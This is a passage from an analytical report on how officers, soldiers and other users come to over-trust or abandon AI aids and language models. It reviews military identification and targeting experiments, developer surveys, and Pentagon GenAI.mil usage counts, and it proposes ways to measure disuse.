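Kim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko, in which later corrective interactions partly repaired a sharp loss of trust. Such repair is desirable if the model has improved. But if an apology persuades an officer to trust a model that still invents references, the officer goes from justified caution to misuse. An explanation is more useful if it helps the officer predict where the model will fail next.

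### Stated uncertainty

A model that marks its uncertain answers could prevent some of the damage, because users would know which answers to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model marks eight of these and nine of the correct ones as uncertain. An officer who checks the 17 marked answers will find most of the errors, and only about 2% of the unmarked answers will be wrong. If the model is overconfident and marks only three of the wrong answers, about 8% of the unmarked ones will be wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% with no marking.

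*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of the research, reports that language models are frequently overconfident. Too much hedging also does harm. Dhuliawala and colleagues gave some participants five right answers with very low confidence, and their later earnings fell to 4.2 cents per question, nearly as low as after five confident errors. Bets fell less than after confident errors, so people seem to forgive a system more easily for being too cautious, but the unreliable confidence scores still made them worse at using it.

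The way a model displays its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared displays that marked uncertainty for individual words or fragments, relations between things in the answer, or the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more but didn't help them detect its errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking, which would make misuse more likely even as it prevented disuse.

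Other experiments confirm that wording affects trust, but not always usefully. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when the sources offer weak support. An officer who sees a footnote may assume, without opening the source, that it supports the claim.

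In *Missing Pieces* (2024), Chen, Sadeh and colleagues tested the effects of stating uncertainty in real work, though not with a language model. They gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Some versions gave a single estimate and others a range from pessimistic to optimistic. Ranges raised trust, although the researchers had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. More cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

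Giving a forecast as a range may protect trust because a disappointing result within the range doesn't look like an error. This could work for a model's estimate of how long a convoy will take to arrive, but not for an invented unit or document, because no range would make that claim partly right.

### Short sessions and the freedom to stop

Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment took under seven minutes on average, and Jones and colleagues' participants had five short conversations in one session. Chen and colleagues' study was closer to ordinary use, because drivers used the tool repeatedly and their earnings depended on when they worked. The paper also cites several earlier studies that measured people's trust in AI over weeks or months. Longer studies matter because people may learn over time which of a model's answers to check.

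Only some of these experiments let participants reject the machine outright. Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose their own forecasts instead, and Anthis and colleagues let them bid nothing. These two experiments are therefore better evidence about disuse than those in which people had to hear the advice. But Dietvorst and colleagues gave no feedback after the choice, and Anthis and colleagues withheld the results of participants' own prompts until the end, so neither experiment can show whether people who give up a tool later return to it, or whether those who keep it give it up after a few more errors.

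## Experiments on military identification aids and targeting advice

Participants in the experiments on AI advice were mostly civilians answering quiz questions or making forecasts. Experiments on target identification are closer to military work. The earlier ones tested aids that mark something as a target or a friend. Like an alarm, such an aid detects one condition, but its user is usually looking at the same scene and can treat the output as a second opinion. More recent experiments recruited cadets, soldiers and officers, and some asked them whether to approve a strike. None of these experiments tested a language model, so their relevance to disuse depends mainly on whether participants saw the machine fail repeatedly and knew that it had failed.

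### Camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues had 91 college students look at 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and say whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with average rates of 27% and 13%. The least reliable aid was wrong on about 90 of the 226 slides, yet the students who used it still tended to trust it too much.

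Disuse of an accurate aid can cause more mistakes than misuse, even among people who are inclined to trust the aid and have a higher rate of misuse. Suppose a student accepts 27% of an aid's wrong answers and rejects 13% of its right ones. Over the 226 slides, the student would make about 6 mistakes from misuse and 26 from disuse with the 90% aid, because it gives so many more right answers than wrong ones. With the 60% aid, the student would make about 24 from misuse and 18 from disuse.

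People adjust better to an imperfect aid if someone tells them how reliable it is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this with a simulated combat identification aid, which sends a signal to a possible target and waits for a reply from a friendly transponder. If none comes, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers told half of the 24 participants how reliable the "unknown" feedback was. Those participants matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability more closely than the others did, who had to work out the reliability themselves.

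In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Canadian defence researcher Justin Hollands described later work on an automatic target detector. People who knew which way the detector was biased identified targets more in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased, so ignoring it because of its bias would have been disuse.

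### Sea mines and drone alerts

Companies that make sonar target-recognition systems for finding sea mines have worried about their widespread disuse. False alarms are an obvious possible cause, so researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested whether they lower trust. Fifty psychology students searched 340 sonar images for mines. After a first guess, each student saw the verdicts of an automated aid and a supposed human teammate, whose answers were scripted. The aid had two versions, both right about 70% of the time. One gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on about 6%, and the other had these figures reversed.

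Trust in the aid fell about equally in both groups as the session went on. But students whose aid mostly missed mines grew more confident in themselves and trusted their teammate more, perhaps because they thought they and the teammate were finding mines the aid had overlooked.

The aid made about 100 errors with each student, but students got no feedback on them after training. A false alarm on a murky sonar image looks much like a real detection, so students may not have known how many there were. They had also been told that the aid compared shapes with a database of known mines, which gave them a reason to excuse its false alarms. The published results cover students' trust in the aid but not whether they followed its advice, so they can't show whether false alarms cause the disuse that the industry reported. They do suggest that the type of error matters only when people can recognise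 the errors. Readers who can't tell which of a chatbot's claims are invented are in a similar position to the students.

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, put 22 US Army drone operators through a 60-minute simulated mission. A target identification system alerted operators to enemy armoured vehicles, and they checked each location with the drone's camera, so they could recognise false alerts. For half of the operators, 10% of the alerts were false, and for the other half, 30% were.

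Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. But operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that they believed the system rather than themselves when they were uncertain. The most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours, trusted the accurate system more than other operators did and the inaccurate one less. However, the 22 participants were divided by system and into three levels of fatigue, leaving fewer than four people per subgroup on average, so the fatigue result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

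Even with the worse system in this experiment, about 70% of alerts were true, a far higher share than in the San Francisco intensive care units, so the lack of a clear cry-wolf effect is unsurprising.

Wilson and colleagues also mention disuse outside the laboratory. The Army's Shadow drone has a highly reliable automatic landing function, yet some operators reject it and land the aircraft by hand, which involves a long checklist and more chances for human error. Wilson and colleagues do not say whether these operators had seen the function fail.

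### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy were asked to protect comrades with a remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and the trainee could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed trainees to fire only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some strangers carried a weapon, and others a camera or a phone. The researchers added labels to some clips to imitate object-recognition software, and made some of those labels wrong.

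Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees preferred to trust their own eyes. The researchers had also told trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have been enough to make some ignore them. If so, a general warning led these trainees to neglect the labels without any history of errors.

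Trainees' confidence in their own judgment may explain why they ignored the labels, but that judgment was not always reliable. In one set of clips, they did far worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, they imply that in the sharper version of the footage trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time with the rifle and about 29% with the camera. An accurate label could have prevented many of those mistakes.

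### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then judged ten aircraft under time pressure, with some features obscured. In most rounds, they then read the opinion of either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. They also read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. The researchers had randomised the advice, so about half of it was wrong under either description.

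Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did: 6.5% versus 11.6% in the paper's main comparison, and 14% versus 23% in its descriptive statistics. The table compares the groups in more detail. Its last three rows cover only AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
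| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still being tested" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimated chance of adopting wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as over-acceptance | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rounds counted as over-rejection | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias, or over-acceptance, as changing an answer to match wrong advice. They define algorithm aversion, or over-rejection, as failing to follow correct advice. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept wrong advice, and the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

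The 44% over-rejection figure is poor evidence that disuse is common among cadets, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. The percentages for cadets are based on 516 rounds, about the number expected if every easier round with AI advice counted. Roughly half of these, or 258, would have come with correct advice, and they recorded 229 rejections. Taken literally, this means cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

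The evidence that cadets resist wrong advice is stronger, but skill may partly explain their resistance. Members of the public did barely better than guessing in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores helps to rule out this explanation, although five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Each participant saw several wrong suggestions but was told the right answers only during practice, before any advice appeared. In an easier round, participants could notice an error by checking the aircraft against the guide, but nobody confirmed it. The experiment therefore measured how people treat an unfamiliar adviser more than how they react to one they know has been wrong. Participants read that the adviser was an algorithm, and it gave only an identification, without reasons, although Defense One's *West Pointers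 can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes it as a chatbot.

### A replica of an Israeli targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI system for recommending targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

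Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. According to a reader's comment on the blog post *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), they received three pieces of source data for each strike. Similarly, in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant experiment, the cry-wolf effect nearly vanished once students could inspect the container behind an alarm. However, the heat image in that experiment showed whether the alarm was true, while source data lets an officer judge a recommendation without proving it right.

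Shereshevsky gives no indication that participants had first seen the system make mistakes. Their reluctance seems to have predated the study or formed when they read the scenario, which makes it algorithm aversion without a cry-wolf effect. Some participants may have known of reported failures of such systems in Gaza, but they would then have been reacting to the systems' reputation and not to repeated errors they had experienced themselves.

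The result also seems to conflict with the reported 20-second reviews of targets from Israel's Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think that reporting is probably wrong and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Both the reports and the experiment could still be accurate, because an officer in an experiment has no superior waiting for targets and no backlog to clear, and knows that researchers are watching. Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

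### War-college officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical AI systems. Each officer read nine descriptions of a system that the Army used in a large war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, how independently it acted, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects trust when the others vary too.

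On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers gave the most precise systems an average rating of 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for those that shared control with people. Officers trusted systems more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. Whether China or an American ally also used the technology made no clear difference to their trust.

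Civilian deaths affected ratings most. Ratings fell by 0.31 from the fewest deaths to the most, nearly three times the 0.11 difference between the lowest and highest precision. The size of these effects depends on the ranges Lushenko chose, so they don't prove that officers care three times as much about deaths as about accuracy. They do suggest that an officer could keep trusting a system after many small errors but lose that trust after one that kills people.

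The officers had never used the systems they rated, because none existed. Lushenko measured trust once and did not observe anyone using or refusing to use a system. He cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined after errors and poor performance, but says his survey could not test for such change. He presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers rated a "new AI-enabled military technology" on the ground, in the air or in space, which is quite different from a chatbot that drafts a paper for a general. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," which suggests a source of disuse that better accuracy might not remove.

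### Why the results point both ways

Students in the study by Dzindolet and colleagues leaned towards misuse, Israeli personnel towards aversion, and Australian trainees towards inattention. Part of the difference comes from what participants could see for themselves. West Point cadets, who had a picture of the aircraft, treated AI and human advice almost alike, changing their answers in 6.5% of rounds with advice from an AI and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst. Israeli personnel preferred the human source until they received more of the underlying information. People seem to care less about the source of a recommendation when they have evidence to judge it by.

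Higher stakes increase caution, and some of that caution is reasonable. Under the cost rule, an officer should require a higher chance of being right before approving a strike that may kill many civilians. But the same standard should apply to a human analyst's recommendation, so high stakes alone do not justify the gap in how officers treated the two sources in the Israeli experiment. Officers might have thought the system less accurate than a human analyst, or expected more blame for trusting a machine. If they simply believed the system was less accurate, and were right, they were well calibrated.

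Rejecting a machine's advice isn't always the cautious choice. In the Israeli experiment, the system recommended strikes, so distrust of it made people hold fire. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite outcome on the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Kahn and colleagues attribute the rejection to that stress and not to earlier false alarms.

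Training may push people toward either misuse or disuse. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this may have helped them resist wrong advice. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust their system, and two crews shot down friendly aircraft. The effect of training therefore depends on what instructors teach about the machine's errors and on what commanders reward.

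The experiments also count errors differently, and neither shows disuse. In the West Point experiment, advice on a question with two possible answers was right only half of the time, which is no better than chance. Anyone who could do better than chance would have done best to ignore all of it, yet every correct suggestion that a participant ignored counted as algorithm aversion. The Australian experiment has the same problem. Its design gave equal weight to correct and incorrect labels, so trainees who ignored them may have lost nothing overall.

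Dzindolet and colleagues' experiment is stronger on this point because their aids were right more often than chance. But a student who is right 95% of the time alone gains little from an aid that is right 60% of the time. The Israeli experiment compared approval rates for two sources and did not check decisions against a known right answer, so an unapproved strike was not necessarily a mistake. Officers who approved fewer strikes could have been missing valid targets or sparing civilians.

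### Explanations and training as remedies

Telling users how reliable a machine is would be the easiest remedy. It suits a combat identification aid, which does one job and whose reliability engineers can measure. An officer using a language model would need separate figures for different tasks, such as summarising a cable, calculating a road march and recalling the range of a missile.

Users also have to be able to believe the figure. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when a note said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, even though its advice was no more accurate. Kahn and colleagues take the increase as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because testing is normally a reason for confidence. However, a supplier's exaggerated claims could presumably have the same effect.

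More detailed information reduced aversion in the Israeli experiment, making it the remedy with the strongest evidence from military personnel. According to the published summaries, it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but it is unclear from them whether it raised approval of the system's recommendations or lowered approval of the human officers'. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made people check the output for themselves worked better.

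A fast system can produce so many recommendations that checking them takes all the time available. Shereshevsky gives the illustration of an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, where a human-led process might identify a hundred in a year. At ten minutes per target, an officer would need more than eight hours to review the evidence for all fifty. Under that pressure, people might stop reading the explanations and go back to accepting or rejecting recommendations based on their source.

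A language model's explanation helps only if the reader can trace it to something outside the model. A model that fabricates a military unit can also fabricate a reason to believe the unit exists. A link to the original intercept would let an officer check the claim, but fluent reasoning alone might only make it more persuasive.

The case for training rests mainly on the West Point comparison, which, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, can't prove that training caused the difference. Cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They had chosen a military career, 72% of them were men compared with 43% of the public sample, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. A better test would randomly assign cadets to a course on AI errors and measure how they treated good and bad advice before and after it.

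Michael Horowitz, one of the paper's authors and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias could be effective, but that cadets' training probably doesn't represent the average military at present. A course aimed only at automation bias could teach soldiers to doubt every output, in which case they will accept fewer wrong answers but may reject more right ones. To help soldiers tell good output from bad, a course would need to include examples of both, with feedback on each.

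## Surveys and usage figures

Unlike participants in most experiments on AI advice, everyday users have months to learn from a chatbot's errors and can usually stop using it when they like. If catching errors causes disuse, surveys of users and counts of people who log in should show some sign of it.

### Trust after hallucinations in everyday use

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, by Adrian Ryser, Florian Allwein and Tim Schlippe, reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who had used a language model, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

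The 49% figure for unchanged trust probably overstates how forgiving people are. Only 68% of users said they had encountered a hallucination, and the rest had little reason to change their minds. If all of the remaining 32% reported unchanged trust, then three-quarters of those who knew they had encountered one lost some trust. The true share is probably lower, because some participants lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. Unchanged trust can also be low trust, since one participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning".

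About 58 participants reported a significant loss of trust, but Ryser and colleagues counted only two who had reduced their use of language models as a supporting tool. Others had gone back to Google for facts. The count of two is probably a minimum, because most questions were open-ended and participants could skip any of them.

Many participants kept using language models but adjusted their checking or trust to the stakes, roughly in line with the cost rule. A quarter said they checked answers more or less carefully depending on the consequences of an error, and 11% said they varied their trust in the same way. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake didn't matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

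However, people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. In this survey, 38% said they always checked answers and 51% said they sometimes did, but some who claimed to check everything admitted relying on summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy.

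The sample was also self-selected. Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and people who had given up on ChatGPT may not have answered a questionnaire about it. They collected the answers between December 2024 and January 2025, and two-thirds of the participants used the free version, so the errors participants described came from models that are now about two years old.

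### Software developers

Surveys of software developers are much larger and cover several years. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which draws on the question-and-answer site's annual survey, reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Their trust fell between 2024 and 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). About 49,000 people answered the 2025 survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of them distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, while 47% used the tools every day.

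If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of developers therefore use tools they distrust (79% plus 46%, minus 100%). This counts against the premise that people who trust a system less will use it less.

Developers may tolerate errors because they can often find them quickly by running the code. Even so, they complained of output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time. Staff officers can't run a plan to see whether it works, so they might be less tolerant.

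The share of developers who use AI tools can also rise while some stop using them. The increase from 62% to 79% between the 2024 and 2025 surveys could mean, for example, that 10 of every 100 developers stopped and 27 others started. A new set of volunteers answers each survey, so the results can't show how many individuals quit.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, over a third fewer than the year before. Our World in Data warns that the question about use also changed. Earlier surveys asked about AI tools in the "development process", and the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents at work, so a rise or fall since 2025 could come partly from the wording. Frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey, so it may miss developers who now ask a chatbot instead, and therefore understate AI use. Ardan Labs' summary of the results, *What the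 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), mentions areas where confidence is growing, so trust may not have kept falling everywhere.

A survey of workers in general comes closer to showing disuse. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than half of the workers surveyed by WalkMe, a company that sells software to help staff adopt new tools, had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand. Only 9% trusted AI for complex tasks. Kane and Chaudhry predicted that members of the armed forces would bypass AI in this way. But workers who bypassed a tool once may have used it many other times, and they may have bypassed it because it was inconvenient rather than because it had made an error before. WalkMe also has a commercial interest in showing that companies struggle with adoption.

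### How many people use GenAI.mil

According to press reports, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later. Both numbers come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who told an audience in June 2026 that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (transcript in Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported this as 1.5 million daily users.

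Other counts make it very unlikely that the figure was daily. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* gave a running total of unique users for February. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported an official figure in May. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, published its own count in June, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) gave one for July. The fullest account is from September, in Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026), which quotes James Mazol, a deputy to Michael.

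| 2026 | Reported users | What the source says it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | DefenseScoop |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, with 57 million prompts | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | Hudson Institute |
| June | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" the platform | Department of War |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users | Kelley |
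| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

Michael's figure of 1.5 million is consistent with the series of running totals. The number of prompts, or requests typed into the platform, is also too low for everyone to have used it daily. If the first 1.1 million users had sent one prompt on each of the roughly 80 working days between early February and late May, they would have sent about 88 million, more than the 57 million that all users had sent since the launch.

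The best public estimate of near-daily use is therefore Mazol's figure of half a million, or about one in six of the department's 3 million personnel. Another 1.2 million had used the platform, but less often. Some may open it weekly, some may have tried it once in December, and some may have given up after noticing that it had made something up. Mazol's figures don't separate these groups, so disuse could be common, but the figures don't show that there was any.

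The figure of 2 million users in one week is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million users ever. The lower number had hardly changed since early July, so officials may have been repeating an old count. The department had also added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, which could have attracted new users. Or the two officials may have defined a user differently. If the weekly figure is right, about two-thirds of the workforce used the platform within seven days, which is good evidence against mass abandonment.

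The starting figure of 80,000 is also doubtful. Michael applied it to the whole department in December 2025, but Mazol said it was the number of people using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. They used tools the military had built for itself, including an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT. Albon (2024) reports in *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* that NIPRGPT had already reached 80,000 users by September 2024. The real number just before GenAI.mil launched was probably higher, which would make the growth smaller.

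Some of the growth also came from people who switched platforms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported that the Air Force planned to close NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil. An airman who switched would count as a new GenAI.mil user despite having already used a language model.

### The order to use it and the first reactions

On the day GenAI.mil launched, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to log in, learn the platform and build it into their work immediately. Posters and a pop-up message on government computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and staff in one senior Army official's office at first wondered whether someone had hacked their machines. The Navy later made GenAI.mil its mandated platform.

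A little over a week after the launch, service members gave mixed accounts of the platform in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*. An infantry corporal had used it to write standard operating procedures and won praise from superiors, but warned that users must check the facts. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, although they lacked doctrinal terms and included some low-quality generic text. A defense official said that the platform's default use of stored web pages was "catastrophic for accuracy" and that most users wouldn't know they could turn it off.

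A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use GenAI.mil until the department explained which tasks it was for. The leader cited missing guidance and earlier scepticism about AI rather than errors by the platform, so this was not a cry-wolf effect. The reservist had seen the platform's faults and still expected it to save time later. Neither person's decision to use or avoid the platform depended on having found mistakes in it, but these are individual cases from its first days, too early to show the effect of months of errors.

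Michael said 50,000 people, about 3% of the 1.5 million users, had taken an hour-long training course with Google, and that others were on a waiting list. When the interviewer raised hallucinations, Michael replied that everything carried risk and that GenAI.mil was for the average employee, not for "the warfighters in central command".

A model that often fails can still be worth using for office work. Michael gave the example of a report to Congress that took five hours with AI instead of 200. Even if staff threw away every unusable draft and wrote the report by hand, the model would save time on average unless more than 97% of its drafts were unusable. This assumes that the five hours include checking, which Michael didn't specify. With savings that large, even staff who distrusted the model would have good reason to keep using it for such reports, so their continued use is weak evidence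 of whether officers would keep using it for planning.

### What the counts can hide

The number of people who "have used" GenAI.mil is a running total, so it cannot fall. It would have stayed at 1.7 million even if all of them had stopped using it on 23 September. A weekly or monthly count can fall, but new users can still offset the people who quit, as in the developer surveys.

Orders to use the platform make the counts even harder to interpret. An officer can log in because Hegseth said to, ask for a summary, and then write their own without reading the generated one. The platform would still record a user and a prompt. An officer who never logs in may also adopt a paragraph that a colleague generated.

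People who leave one platform may have moved to another. The Army kept its own tool, CamoGPT, and a separate workspace with more than 23 commercial models, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*. A soldier who switched to CamoGPT because it can answer questions about Army doctrine would appear in GenAI.mil's records as a lost user. Someone might also give up on Gemini after it invents a reference and switch to ChatGPT within GenAI.mil, which would leave the platform's total unchanged.

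Partial disuse is the hardest kind to detect from usage totals. Suppose an officer sends a model 95 prompts a month for drafting and five for planning, then notices that it has invented a military unit and stops asking it about plans. The officer's total falls by only 5%, even though the officer no longer uses the model for planning at all. GenAI.mil's public totals don't distinguish between tasks.

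Usage could also fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department lacked computing capacity and needed to match models more carefully to their uses. If it responded by rationing the larger models, a drop in prompts might look like disillusionment. Personnel have also set up hundreds of thousands of agents, and if the department counts the requests that agents send, prompts could keep rising even as people lost interest.

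### Measurements that would reveal disuse

The department could learn much more from retention, the share of people still using a system some time after they started. It could count how many of the people who first used GenAI.mil in January, for example, still used it three and six months later, separately for drafting, research and planning. The count would show departures even if new users kept joining, and it would show if use collapsed for one kind of task. It would have to include the Army's other tools, so that switching to one of them was not mistaken for disuse.

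Retention figures don't show why people leave. The platform could let users report wrong answers, and analysts could then compare those users' behaviour over the following weeks with that of similar users who had reported nothing. If 30% of the first group stopped asking about plans and only 12% of the second did, errors would be a likely cause. But people who report errors may have been more sceptical to begin with. A fairer test would give a more accurate model to a randomly chosen half of the units a few months before the others. If noticing errors drives people away, fewer should leave in the units with the better model.

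Even a clear fall in use after errors could be justified. It is disuse if the current model, with normal checking, would have produced better work than the officers did, or saved time without making the work worse. To test this, researchers could give the model some of the questions that officers no longer ask it, and have experts grade its answers and the officers' own work without knowing which was which. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates or any internal assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

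For people who keep using the platform, the useful measure is what they do with its answers. Analysts could compare drafts with final documents and check whether users open the cited sources. An exercise could mix correct and incorrect answers in known proportions to test whether staff reject mainly the incorrect ones. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* found scant evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring the effects of AI on its users.

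Surveys would still be necessary to learn people's reasons, and Ryser and colleagues recommend combining them with chat logs and following the same users over time. In the armed forces, such surveys would have to be anonymous. Most people who spoke to DefenseScoop about the launch asked not to be named, and several worried about who could see their prompts. Officers who think a commander is reading the logs may keep logging in to a system they no longer believe, and may also be reluctant to admit their distrust on a signed questionnaire.
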